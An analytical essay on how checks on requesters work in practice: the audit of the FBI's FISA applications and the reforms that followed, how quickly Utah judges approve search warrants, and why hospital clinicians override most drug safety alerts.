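Orpett and Wittes argue that the audit is much less alarming than the headlines about it. In their view, the errors were "mostly technical", and the few material ones did not change the result of any application. They conclude that the flaws the auditors found in a safeguard could lead the FBI to mislead the court on something important, but that the auditors found no sign that it was doing so regularly.

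Some of the numbers suggest that the FBI's FISA applications were mostly accurate. The first 14 that the FBI rechecked contained about 2,651 factual statements. It flagged 64 of these, or 2.4%, and only one was material. The applications averaged nearly 200 factual statements each, and even a careful agent will get some dates wrong in a document that long.

"Mostly technical" is a generous description of the errors, though. Slightly more than half of them (110 of 209) fall into two categories that Orpett and Wittes themselves find more troubling: statements that differ from the source document and statements for which nobody could find support. Orpett and Wittes also understate the share of files that were missing, giving it as .03 percent when the correct figure is 2.6 percent (183 of 7,000).

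The Justice Department, which had filed the applications, also decided which of the errors were material, in an assessment ordered by the court. The auditors did not judge materiality themselves, but they did look at 34 earlier accuracy reviews by FBI and Justice Department lawyers, who had identified about 390 problems and classed none as material. An outsider can't tell whether those problems were trivial or the lawyers were reluctant to call them material.

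The most serious weakness in the reply is that the auditors weren't looking for omissions. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, they only compared each application with its Woods File. The worst failures in the Page case were omissions, so the audit could have missed a second Page case in its own sample. Even so, two of the four material errors were omissions: the missing context about provoking law enforcement and a missing statement about a source's reliability.

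The sample was also small. If one in twenty of the 3,399 applications, or about 170, had been invalid, a random sample of 29 would have contained none of them 23% of the time. The auditors picked these 29 by judgment rather than at random, so the sample's error rates don't carry over to the other applications.

The known errors in these 29 applications therefore probably didn't change the outcome, as Orpett and Wittes say. But the audit can't show whether the Page case was typical, because the auditors didn't search the case files for what the applications left out.

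### Court orders and accuracy reviews

The FISC responded to the December 2019 report by requiring the government to review its compliance, draw up a plan to fix the process and report back regularly. It appointed David Kris, an outside lawyer, to help assess the plan, and the government accepted most of his recommendations. In April 2020 the court ordered the department to examine the 29 applications from the audit. By the end of August 2021, the government had filed at least ten updates, according to Orpett and Wittes.

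The judges learned a lot this way that the FBI hadn't volunteered, but only because the Inspector General had found the problems first. The Inspector General's staff work for the Justice Department but don't prepare applications, and they could read the FBI's files, so they were a source of information that the requester hadn't chosen. But they reported more than three years after the court first approved surveillance of Page, too late to affect that decision.

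Until July 2021, a program manager at FBI headquarters swore to the facts in a FISA application. The manager typically had no detailed knowledge of the case and relied on the field office. The field agent now swears to the facts. This could help judges when they rule, because the agent should be able to answer difficult questions at a hearing.

Accuracy reviews look at a sample of applications after the court has approved them. In 2021, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that FBI lawyers reviewed one or two applications at each field office every six months. Justice Department lawyers visited 25 to 30 field offices a year and reviewed at least one application at each. During the period the auditors studied, the FBI made about 680 applications a year concerning U.S. persons. Justice Department lawyers used to tell the FBI in advance which applications they would review, but the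 department told the court that it planned to stop. This should strengthen deterrence, because agents could no longer correct only the files they knew would be reviewed.

In May 2020 the same lawyers also began reviewing some applications for completeness by searching for omitted facts that the court should have had. This change addresses what went wrong in the Page case more directly than any other the FBI and the department made. The officials told the auditors that these reviews had already proved useful, though they take a lot of time. But the lawyers belong to the office that drafts the applications and argues for them in court. They also review only a sample, so a judge usually can't count on anyone having searched the case file for omissions.

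### Outside advisers to the court

An amicus curiae ("friend of the court") advises a court without being a party to the case. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people, including two lawyers added in February 2026 and four technologists.

Under the U.S. Code, the court must appoint an amicus when an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. In other cases it may appoint one. The applications to monitor Page depended mainly on facts, such as whether Steele was reliable, so they didn't trigger the requirement.

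Congress has since limited amici to the specific issues that the court identifies (*Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2024). A judge who doesn't suspect an omission won't identify it as an issue, so the amicus can't raise it.

An amicus can still give the judge arguments that the requester didn't choose. The court had one when it refused the FBI's classified surveillance technique in January 2025. Supplying new facts is harder. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) reports that reformers have proposed guaranteeing amici access to all the information before the court. The government supplies that information too, so an amicus would need access to the FBI's case file to find what an application leaves out.

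Amici can't appeal either. Only the government can, and it has no reason to appeal an approval, so a higher court can normally correct only wrongful refusals. Some commentators want to let amici appeal. The Congressional Research Service doubts that this would be constitutional, because a person who appeals must have suffered a concrete injury from the decision, and an adviser has not suffered one.

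*Amendment to H.R. 8035* (Roy, 2026) proposed giving the Senate a role in suggesting candidates to advise the court. That change alone wouldn't give the advisers more facts.

### What the 2024 law makes the government disclose

The 2024 act also requires that the facts in an application be sworn and that the application include any potentially exculpatory information "known to the applicant or declarant" that isn't already covered. In the invented case, an agent who knows about the engineer's report to the security office has to tell the judge.

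The weak point is the word "known". The agents on the Page case hadn't asked Steele's handling agent to approve their description, so they could have said they knew of no objection. The supervisor who did ask about Page's past got a false answer. An agent who doesn't look for exculpatory information has nothing to disclose, and the rule does little to make agents look. The act does require the Attorney General to issue procedures for reviewing case files, so that applications concerning U.S. persons are accurate and complete. How much this helps depends on who reviews the files and how much they read.

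Another new rule requires the applicant to certify that the Attorney General or a government attorney knows of everything that might reasonably call the application into question. For wiretaps and physical searches, this certification means only that the doubts have reached the requester's own lawyers. The rule for business records is stricter, because the applicant must state that the application itself "fairly reflects" all such information. A judge can therefore be more confident of hearing about doubts when the FBI wants a company's records than when it wants to listen to someone's calls.

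For applications to monitor U.S. persons, Congress also requires attorneys designated by the court to write an analysis of the evidence and its weaknesses. The court's staff were already writing such analyses in 2013, according to Walton's letter, so the requirement mostly makes an existing practice compulsory. These attorneys can notice when an application lacks something they expect, such as a statement about a source's reliability. But the Page applications included a reliability statement, and nothing in the text showed that it was wrong.

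The more promising rules force the government to address particular topics:

- **Earlier results:** To renew surveillance of a U.S. person, the government must summarize the intelligence it has obtained so far or explain why it has obtained none. Where practical, the judge who approved the original order also decides on the renewal.
- **Political sources:** If information comes solely from a political organization or its funding, the application must identify the organization, and the government must have corroborated the information and explain how.
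- **Press reports:** If information comes from the media, the application must identify the authors and explain how the government corroborated it.

The government still writes the answers, but if it skips one of these topics, the gap is now visible, and a reviewer can compare a false answer with the file. The act raised the maximum sentence for a false declaration to the court to ten years in prison, and requires at least suspension without pay or removal for federal employees who intentionally mislead the court. Such penalties work better against false statements than against omissions, because it is harder to prove that an omission was deliberate. However, the required topics cover only what lawmakers thought of. A rule about political sources would probably have exposed more about Steele's reports, which Democrats had funded, but not Page's past contact with the CIA.

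The new requirements for wiretap applications took effect on August 18, 2024, 120 days after the act became law, according to the U.S. Code's *Applications for court orders*. They remain in force despite the lapse of Section 702 because the rules for individual wiretap orders and for amici are in a different part of FISA, Title I. The act also required the court to appoint an amicus for the yearly Section 702 certifications unless it finds a reason not to, but that duty will rarely apply unless Congress restores the program.

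If Congress doesn't renew Section 702, Title I will govern the surveillance now done under it, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the 2024 act's rules will matter more. The act gives judges less help with foreign targets because it requires the court attorneys' written analysis and the summary of earlier results only for U.S. persons.

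## How long judges spend on a search warrant

The median review of a search warrant application in Utah took about three minutes between March 2017 and January 2020. Most courts keep no record of how long reviews take, but Utah's electronic warrant system logs the second at which a judge opens each affidavit. De Figueiredo and colleagues used these logs to time the reviews of 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to 119 judges and magistrates.

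### What the clock records

Suppose an officer wants to search an apartment for stolen laptops. In an electronic warrant system, the officer picks a template with the standard wording and adds the facts of the case, a statement of the officer's experience, and a description of the apartment and the laptops. In some districts, a prosecutor usually reads the draft affidavit. The system then alerts the judge on call by email, text message or pager. Review time is measured from when the judge opens the affidavit until the judge either refuses it and gives a reason, or approves it and sends back a warrant that the system has mostly filled in.

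At best, other states record when the officer submitted the affidavit and when the judge decided, so an hour in which the affidavit sat unopened would count as review. Utah's extra timestamp excludes that wait. The recorded review time should still overstate reading time, because it includes any editing of the warrant and any interruptions. One refusal has a recorded time of 126 days, presumably because the judge forgot about it. A very short review time can therefore show that a judge didn't read the whole affidavit, though a long one isn't evidence of careful reading.

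| Outcome | Number | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

(Times are in minutes and seconds.)

Judges finished 3,684 reviews, or 11%, within a minute. Excluding withdrawn applications, 93% were approved at the first submission and 98% in the end. If withdrawals count as failures, the figures are 90% and 97%. About 70% of the applications that failed at first succeeded later. Some of those officers presumably added a missing fact, as a refusal is supposed to make them do. Others may have just tried again. One officer submitted an application during three different on-call shifts and failed each time.

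Refusals took more than twice as long as approvals. They could be quicker, since a judge can refuse after finding one requirement missing but must check them all before approving. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an affidavit expecting to approve it and do so quickly if everything looks normal. Judges may also spend some of the extra time writing the reason for refusal. Still, refusing every twentieth affidavit without reading it wouldn't take seven minutes, so the refusals are evidence that judges respond to the contents of at least some affidavits.

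### Review time and the length of the affidavit

The median approved affidavit is 979 words long, or about four double-spaced pages. Adults read nonfiction at an average of 238 words per minute, so an average reader would need just over four minutes. Judges probably read legal documents faster, so de Figueiredo and colleagues tested speeds from 350 to 650 words per minute.

At 350 words per minute, a judge would need 2 minutes 48 seconds to read the median affidavit, which is 979 words long. The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. A judge who read that affidavit and approved the warrant in that time would have two seconds to decide whether the facts amount to probable cause and to issue the warrant. At 650 words per minute, the judge would finish reading in a minute and a half, but that is roughly the speed at which people scan a page for particular words, and they understand much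 less at that speed.

But a judge may not need to read every word. The researchers used a language model to separate the facts of each case from the standard wording and the officer's credentials, and found that the median affidavit contains only 465 words of facts. A judge reading 350 words per minute can read those in 1 minute 20 seconds, which leaves a minute and a half to think. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. That is plausible, but skimming credentials the judge has already read does much less harm than skimming the evidence.

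The fastest reviews are harder to defend. One affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts to justify entering a home at night without knocking, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds. Even at 650 words per minute, the judge could have read only about 500 words, less than a fifth of the affidavit.

The researchers also checked whether longer affidavits took longer to review. The correlation was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo took this as a sign of "perfunctory reading". But a few long interruptions can hide the effect of length in a correlation of this kind, and the slowest approval in the data took 43 hours from start to finish. When the researchers controlled for the type of case, the judge's background and other factors, every 600 extra words added about a minute.

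The medians for different types of crime also suggest that judges spend more time on the types with longer affidavits, even if they rush many individual ones. Affidavits about motor vehicle offenses, mostly drunk driving, had a median of 659 words and took 1:58 to approve. Those about violent crime had 1,190 words and took 3:17, and those about vice and morals offenses had 1,416 words and took 3:49. The researchers see little relationship between length and time in these figures once they set motor vehicle cases aside. However, dividing the median words by the median minutes gives a similar pace for all three types, between 335 and 371 words per minute.

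### Differences between judges

About half of the judges had a median review time of three minutes or less. Twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few had a median of around one minute. In one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. The districts differed much less from one another, and in six of the eight the median approval took around 2 minutes 50 seconds.

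Approval rates also varied within districts, with some judges approving nearly every application and others less than 80%. These figures are partly estimates, because Utah's records don't show which judge refused an application. De Figueiredo and colleagues assumed it was the judge on call, and left out two districts where they couldn't work out the on-call schedule.

Suppose two judges receive the same mix of applications, and one approves them all while the other refuses 20%. If 5% of the applications are bad, the first judge wrongly approves that 5% and the second wrongly refuses at least 15% of all applications. If 20% are bad, the first wrongly approves 20% and the second may make no mistakes. The two judges' error rates add up to at least 20% whatever share of the applications is bad, but we can't tell from the approval rates alone how many of the errors each judge made.

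Real judges don't all receive the same mix of applications. Several Utah police officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favorable judge came on duty. Strict judges would then see fewer weak applications and lenient judges more, which would make their approval rates more alike than if they had reviewed identical applications.

Judges also disagree about how much certainty probable cause requires. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges expressed it as a percentage, and their answers ranged from 10% to 90%. A judge who requires 30% and a judge who requires 60% will sometimes decide differently on the same affidavit, even if both read all of it.

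With other factors held constant, each additional year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less per approval. This could mean that judges get better at spotting what matters or that they pay less attention as they read more affidavits. Judges who had been defense lawyers approved warrants more than two minutes faster than others, and former prosecutors were more likely to refuse. The researchers had expected former prosecutors to be quicker and more lenient. They caution that these correlations don't establish causes.

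### What the approved warrants contained

To find out whether judges were approving bad warrants, de Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of 231 approved ones. They expected most to be justified, but found several with little or no basis for probable cause. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car's passenger seat and wanted DNA from the two people inside, but the affidavit gave no facts connecting DNA to the case. In another, an officer had traced an illegal video to one internet subscriber and got permission to search everyone who lived at the address. The officer filed that affidavit in 2013, before the system recorded when judges opened affidavits, so it's impossible to tell from the timestamps whether the judge rushed the review.

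More often the defects were minor, such as a missing address or a confusing sentence. Judges seemed to have copied the officer's wording into the warrant without correcting it.

The researchers then looked at "minute warrants", which judges had approved within sixty seconds. Excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, there were 1,863, and their median review time was 43 seconds. Their affidavits were about as long as those for other warrants, so length doesn't explain the speed. In a random sample of 40, the researchers found a search warrant that should have been an arrest warrant, and several that gave police broad access to phones and other devices without enough facts to support it.

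One judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant didn't say whose phone it was or where to find it, so its wording allowed the police to seize any phone that fit the description. The omission was probably harmless, but anyone who read the one-line description would have noticed it.

These examples show that judges miss visible defects, but not how often. The researchers don't give the number of bad warrants in either sample, so we can't tell whether the one-minute warrants were worse than the others. Calculating the share of bad applications that judges catch would also require counting the ones they refused, but Utah deletes refused affidavits within months.

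### The Breonna Taylor warrant

A no-knock warrant lets police enter a home without announcing themselves. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, used one to break down Breonna Taylor's door, and they shot her dead. She was not a suspect. According to press reports that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, the judge who approved the warrant had signed five no-knock warrants in twelve minutes. That is an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds each, not much faster than the typical approval in Utah.

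To justify a no-knock entry, police need evidence that the people inside are dangerous or likely to destroy evidence. The affidavit contained little or no such evidence about Taylor or her boyfriend. A judge who read it could have noticed this and refused the no-knock entry or asked for more facts.

Another problem was that the officers had lied under oath to get the warrant, as De Figueiredo and colleagues write that later investigations showed. More time might not have revealed this. It is also disputed whether the warrant caused Taylor's death. In 2024, a federal judge attributed her death to her boyfriend's actions instead. But the case shows how much can depend on a few minutes of review, since the police may be searching an innocent person's home.

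### Two minutes in 1984

Judges were just as quick to review warrants when officers brought the papers in person as they are now that software lets them approve one from home with a few clicks. For *The Search Warrant Process* (1984), Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter's team watched 84 reviews in an American city they called River City. The median review took 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the mean was 2 minutes 48 seconds. The magistrates refused seven of the 84 applications, or 8%.

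These reviews were somewhat shorter than Utah's, although the comparison is rough. The team watched reviews in only one city, the affidavits may have been shorter, and Utah's times include issuing the warrant. A researcher was also watching the magistrates, which probably didn't speed up their reviews. When the magistrates questioned an officer, they often asked for something already in the affidavit.

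### Innocent explanations

When de Figueiredo and colleagues showed their early results to judges and lawyers, many said that some warrants don't need much reading. The usual example was drunk driving, where police want a blood test before the alcohol disappears and the affidavits are nearly identical. Judges did approve these warrants faster, in a median of 1:58, but leaving them out raises the median approval time only from 2:50 to 3:11. Leaving out resubmissions, where the judge may need to check only what was missing before, adds three seconds.

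The researchers also removed every affidavit that closely matched another one, and the median fell to about 2:40. This test is less convincing because it discards careful reviews along with quick ones. If a judge spends ten minutes on the first of five matching affidavits and thirty seconds on each of the others, the test removes all five.

Expertise is harder to rule out as an explanation for quick reviews. Small studies suggest that lawyers and judges skip irrelevant passages and reread difficult ones, so an experienced judge may find an affidavit's weak point in a minute. The researchers answer that facts near the end can undermine facts near the beginning. A judge who stops reading once the case looks strong enough may also approve a search for ten items when the affidavit justifies only three. These are good reasons to read to the end, but they don't show how often stopping early leads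 to a mistake.

Prosecutors may have removed the bad applications before judges see them. In three of the seven cities that Van Duizend and colleagues visited, judges gave this as the reason for their high approval rates. Prosecutors rejected few applications outright, but people in the system estimated that prosecutors asked for more information in 10% of cases in one city and in a third to a half in another. In Utah, however, judges didn't approve warrants significantly faster when a lawyer had checked the affidavit first. With refusals and withdrawals included, the checked affidavits took almost two minutes longer, perhaps because prosecutors get involved in the more complicated cases. Screening could therefore explain why judges approve so many applications, but it doesn't explain why they are so quick.

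The recorded times may sometimes be too short. Some judges said the system had logged them out in the middle of a review, and the clock may have restarted when they logged back in. The researchers found no sign of this but admit that their version of the data might not show it. The shortest times look suspicious. Of the warrants reviewed in a minute or less, a tenth took nine seconds or less, which is barely enough time to open a document and click a button. Either those judges signed without reading or the clock missed part of the review. Timing errors would have to affect thousands of reviews to change the overall median much.

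Nobody knows how long a proper review should take. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a journal that recommends new legal scholarship, notes this gap but still finds the results concerning. One reason he cites is that most judges refuse at least 4% or 5% of applications, which casts doubt on colleagues who refuse none. On the whole, the checks show that drunk-driving forms and resubmissions don't explain the three-minute median. Expertise might explain much of it, but not how a judge could review 2,700 words in 46 seconds.

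### What a judge risks

A judge who refuses a warrant has to give a reason and may face the same application again. The refusal also delays an investigation and may annoy an officer whom the judge will soon see again. In a serious case, the judge may worry about leaving a dangerous person free. One judge told Van Duizend and colleagues that for a notorious murderer, "I might torture the standard".

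A judge who approves a bad warrant faces few consequences. Judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings. A defendant can ask the trial court to exclude the evidence, but a study of 7,500 cases in nine counties found that such requests succeeded in only 0.69% of cases. The court can admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the police relied on it in good faith. Many searches never lead to a trial. One judge remembered telling officers "This is a bad warrant, so don't shoot nobody" and instructing them to just get the drugs off the street.

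Elections probably don't add much pressure. De Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that voters notice decisions on search warrants, and Utah's judges run unopposed and almost always keep their seats.

Judges who read warrant applications slowly have less time for other work. Utah judges call their turn on warrant duty "Signing Week" because they also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, some of them late at night. Search warrant applications across the state rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 in 2019. A judge who spends ten minutes on an application instead of three gets no credit for it, and the officer waiting for the warrant may resent the delay.

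Judges may not know that they are rushing. The judges Van Duizend and colleagues interviewed estimated that a review took three to ten minutes, but the average in the observed cases was less than three. Decades later, Utah judges were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute. A judge who never sees the timestamps and rarely hears how a search turned out has little information to correct a wrong estimate.

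No one has measured how much each of these pressures affects decisions, but their direction is fairly clear. Officers can make the problem worse by taking more applications to the judges who ask the fewest questions. Across the seven cities in the 1984 report, a fifth of the judges handled at least 45% of the applications. In one city, a single judge had signed 53% of the warrants in the sample. That judge remembered refusing only one application in a long career, and attributed the popularity to living near an expressway exit, which was convenient for officers at night.

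## How overrides become routine in hospitals

In hospitals, the person who wants to do something often also decides whether to go ahead, whereas a police officer who wants a warrant needs a judge's approval. If a doctor orders a drug that the software flags as unsafe for the patient, or opens the record of someone they don't seem to be treating, a warning appears. The doctor can usually continue by giving a reason, without anyone else's approval.

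Suppose a patient's record lists an allergy to morphine because it once made her vomit. A doctor orders codeine, a drug in the same class, and the software displays an alert because of the listed allergy. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason such as "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Vomiting is usually a side effect of morphine rather than a sign of an allergy, so the override is probably right.

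### Where the range of 49% to 96% comes from

The often-cited finding that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 literature review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues. The review found 17 papers on how doctors respond to these alerts, and the range spans the override rates in those papers. The systems they studied are now at least twenty years old. The review also said that many overrides may be justified.

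Some recent override rates are even higher. At a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). Staff there override about 81% of all alerts that interrupt their work. A recent review of allergy alerts reported override rates of 44% to 97%.

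The problem extends beyond drug alerts. In the first half of 2023, the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, had about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert, not counting those for drug interactions and allergies. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues found in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) that eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode about 95% of the alerts of these eleven kinds and 75% of the rest.

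### Right 95% of the time without looking

Clinicians might override alerts because they have stopped looking at them, which psychologists call habituation. They might also override them because they know that most are false or irrelevant, which is sensible discounting and requires no carelessness. Habituation and discounting can produce the same override rate.

In an invented example, five of every 100 alerts matter. A clinician who overrides all 100 without reading them makes the right decision 95 times. The table compares this clinician with two others. One reads every alert but misses one of the five real dangers and needlessly changes ten sound orders. The other never makes a mistake.

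| Clinician | Alerts overridden | Dangers caught | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reads | 100 | 0 of 5 | 95 |
| Reads, with some mistakes | 86 | 4 of 5 | 89 |
| Never makes a mistake | 95 | 5 of 5 | 100 |

The clinician who never reads the alerts makes the right decision more often than the one who reads them and catches four dangers out of five, so a hospital that rated its staff on this measure would reward the wrong person. The clinician who skips the alerts also learns the wrong lesson from experience, because 19 out of 20 overrides do no harm.

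Reading alerts also takes time. If each alert takes 20 seconds, the second clinician spends 33 minutes on 100 alerts, or about eight minutes for each danger caught. That time is well spent if the danger is a fatal allergic reaction, but probably not if it is an itch. More generally, checking is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the share of alerts that matter, *L* is the harm done by missing a real danger, and *k* is the effort of checking an alert. With *p* at 5%, the harm has to be more than 20 times as large as the effort, even if checking always reveals the danger.

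The share of five in 100 is close to what *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) found at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. The hospital's software produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists working in pairs checked the 647 that were severe or warned about duplicate prescriptions. They judged that 535 of these were medically correct but only 105 mattered for the patient. For example, a warning that two drugs can together raise potassium might be correct but not matter because the patient's potassium was normal.

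Those 105 alerts are 5.8% of the total. The true share of useful alerts could be higher, because the pharmacists didn't check the milder alerts, and 16% of those they did check were useful. But the hospital had reviewed the software before introducing it and switched off 12 of its 19 types of check. A hospital that used the software as delivered would probably have had a lower share of useful alerts.

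Following every alert wouldn't have been enough to keep the patients safe either. The pharmacists intervened 244 times to improve patients' treatment, and the software hadn't prompted 158 of those interventions.

Some alerts appear when the person who sees them can't do much about them. One at the Mayo Clinic prompts doctors to verify the list of drugs that a new patient takes at home. It appears if the doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it, and staff override it 99% of the time. Another, about suicidal thoughts, can appear because the patient's list of past and present problems includes a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for the hospital stay. Nurses can't act on it from within the alert, and they override it 98% of the time. These overrides are hard to blame on habituation, at least at first.

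### Reviewers' judgments of the overrides

To find out whether overrides are right, someone has to examine the patients' records afterwards. In *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-Rides in the Intensive Care Unit* (2018), Wong, Amato and colleagues did this for 2,448 overrides and judged 82% of them appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

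At these rates, inappropriate overrides made up less than a fifth of the total but came before more than half of the harm. This is a correlation, and the sickest patients may have had both more inappropriate overrides and more harm. But the difference was still about sixfold after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reported that doctors treating outpatients overrode 53% of their alerts, and that reviewers judged 53% of those overrides appropriate. The share was higher for the intensive care doctors. The difference may be due more to the alerts than to the doctors, since an override is more likely to be appropriate when more of the alerts are false.

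*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai hospital where pharmacists judge some overrides as they happen. When a doctor gives a reason for overriding a warning, the software sends the prescription to a pharmacist if one is online. In 2024, pharmacists decided 1,089 such cases and approved 868 (80%). If a pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription, whereas Microsoft's system for administrator rights treats unanswered requests as refused.

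These studies suggest that about half to four-fifths of overrides are justified, which is too many for habituation to be the obvious explanation. But many overrides are still mistakes, and a clinician who overrode every alert without reading it would also be right much of the time.

### Habit or judgment?

The two explanations predict different patterns of overrides. A clinician who sensibly discounts alerts should override false ones more often than real ones, while a clinician who has stopped reading them should override both at the same rate.

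The Alabama hospital's figures look like habit:

| Allergy alerts | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Past reaction potentially life-threatening | 98.5% |
| Past reaction not life-threatening | 98.9% |
| Ordered drug is the one on the allergy list | 98.7% |
| Ordered drug is in the same class as the one on the list | 99.0% |
| No record that the patient had received the drug before | 98.8% |
| Patient had received the drug before | 98.9% |

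In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, which suggests the patient could tolerate it. If prescribers were relying on this history, they should have overridden those alerts much more often than the rest, but the override rates differed by only a tenth of a percentage point. Physicians also told Masud and colleagues informally that they often know when a false alert is coming and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default one.

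But if nearly all the alerts in every row of the table are false, a careful prescriber would also override nearly all of them. Prescribers can ask patients which drugs they have taken elsewhere, and a patient who reacted badly to codeine may be fine with another opioid. Using past doses as evidence that an alert is false is also circular, because many patients had received the drug after someone overrode an earlier alert. Nor does a record of a dose show how the patient reacted to it. The figures are consistent with habituation but don't prove it.

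The outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues is a better test because reviewers judged whether the overrides were appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. The reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. By their judgment, doctors wrongly overrode about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts, compared with six of every 100 allergy alerts. Doctors who were discounting alerts sensibly should have overridden the two kinds at very different rates. The reviewers may have been too strict about the kidney overrides, but they would have had to be wrong about most of them to close the gap.

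Clinicians describe overriding alerts out of both habit and judgment. In *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed 20 Australian doctors and pharmacists the 20 alerts that appeared most often at a teaching hospital. One doctor said that alerts about standard anti-nausea drugs come up almost daily "and we just click past". The doctor explained, reasonably, that anesthetists prescribe these drugs all the time and know the risk. Other participants paid more attention when the dose was high or the patient was frail.

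A hospital pharmacist noticed that the word "Major" seemed less important when it appeared on every alert. Ignoring useless alerts is sensible, but it can lead to habituation. A doctor correctly learns that one alert is useless, starts to recognize the window instead of reading it, and then clicks past a different alert that looks the same.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Laboratory experiments suggest that people also miss rare things when they are trying to find them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up sooner when tools were rare, since "no tool" was nearly always the right answer.

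At the Erlangen hospital, about one alert in 17 mattered, which falls between the experiment's two lower frequencies. The experiment's miss rates don't apply directly to hospitals, because an alert appears in the middle of the screen and the doctor has to judge whether it matters instead of hunting for it. Doctors also have patients to worry about, while the volunteers risked nothing. Still, the experiment shows that people can miss a larger share of real alerts when those alerts are rare, even if nobody has decided to ignore them.

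Some misses may be errors in responding rather than in seeing. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment but let people correct their last answer. Most of the extra misses disappeared, so the volunteers had often noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. Wolfe's group later found that allowing corrections didn't work for harder searches. If doctors make the same kind of mistake, a chance to undo an override might help with obvious dangers, such as an exact match with a listed allergy, but less with subtle ones. Users who click through permission prompts from AI agents may also make this mistake.

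### Reminders, warnings and hard stops

If clinicians override nearly every alert, a hospital can make overriding harder. The Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital uses three levels of alert. Its software checked about 2.6 million prescriptions in 2024 and flagged 123,914 as "irrational", meaning they broke one of its rules.

| Level | What the doctor has to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
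|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Change the prescription or write down a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

When a prescription triggers a mandatory alert, often called a hard stop, the software won't issue it until the doctor changes it. The result for these alerts therefore doesn't show whether doctors read them or agreed with them. The difference between reminders and warnings is more informative, because doctors can override both on their own but must write a reason to override a warning. That requirement was enough of a nuisance, or made them think enough, that they abandoned more than half of the prescriptions that triggered warnings.

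The hospital didn't assign the levels at random, so other differences could explain part of the gap. Doctors' responses depended heavily on the type of error. They heeded the software on 68% of the prescriptions it flagged for the wrong dose or frequency, but on only 1.7% of those it flagged because the drug didn't match the diagnosis. A wrong dose is easy to fix, whereas a doctor who has chosen a drug for a diagnosis usually has a reason. If the hospital used reminders mainly for mismatched diagnoses, reminders would have looked ineffective no matter what they required the doctor to do.

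A single rule also strongly affected the results. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosage limits for mometasone, a nasal spray, in children aged three to eleven. The number of mometasone prescriptions flagged for the wrong dose rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors abandoned 85% of the flagged mometasone prescriptions. These made up 37% of all the prescriptions the system stopped, and without them its overall success rate would have been 24% instead of 33%.

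Stopping a prescription doesn't always prevent a mistake. Tang and colleagues measured how often doctors gave way to the rules, which may be wrong for a particular patient. If the Erlangen hospital had put a hard stop on all 647 alerts that its pharmacists checked, it would have blocked 542 orders that needed no change and 105 that did. Doctors who are sure they are right may also look for a way around a hard stop, for instance by entering a different diagnosis.

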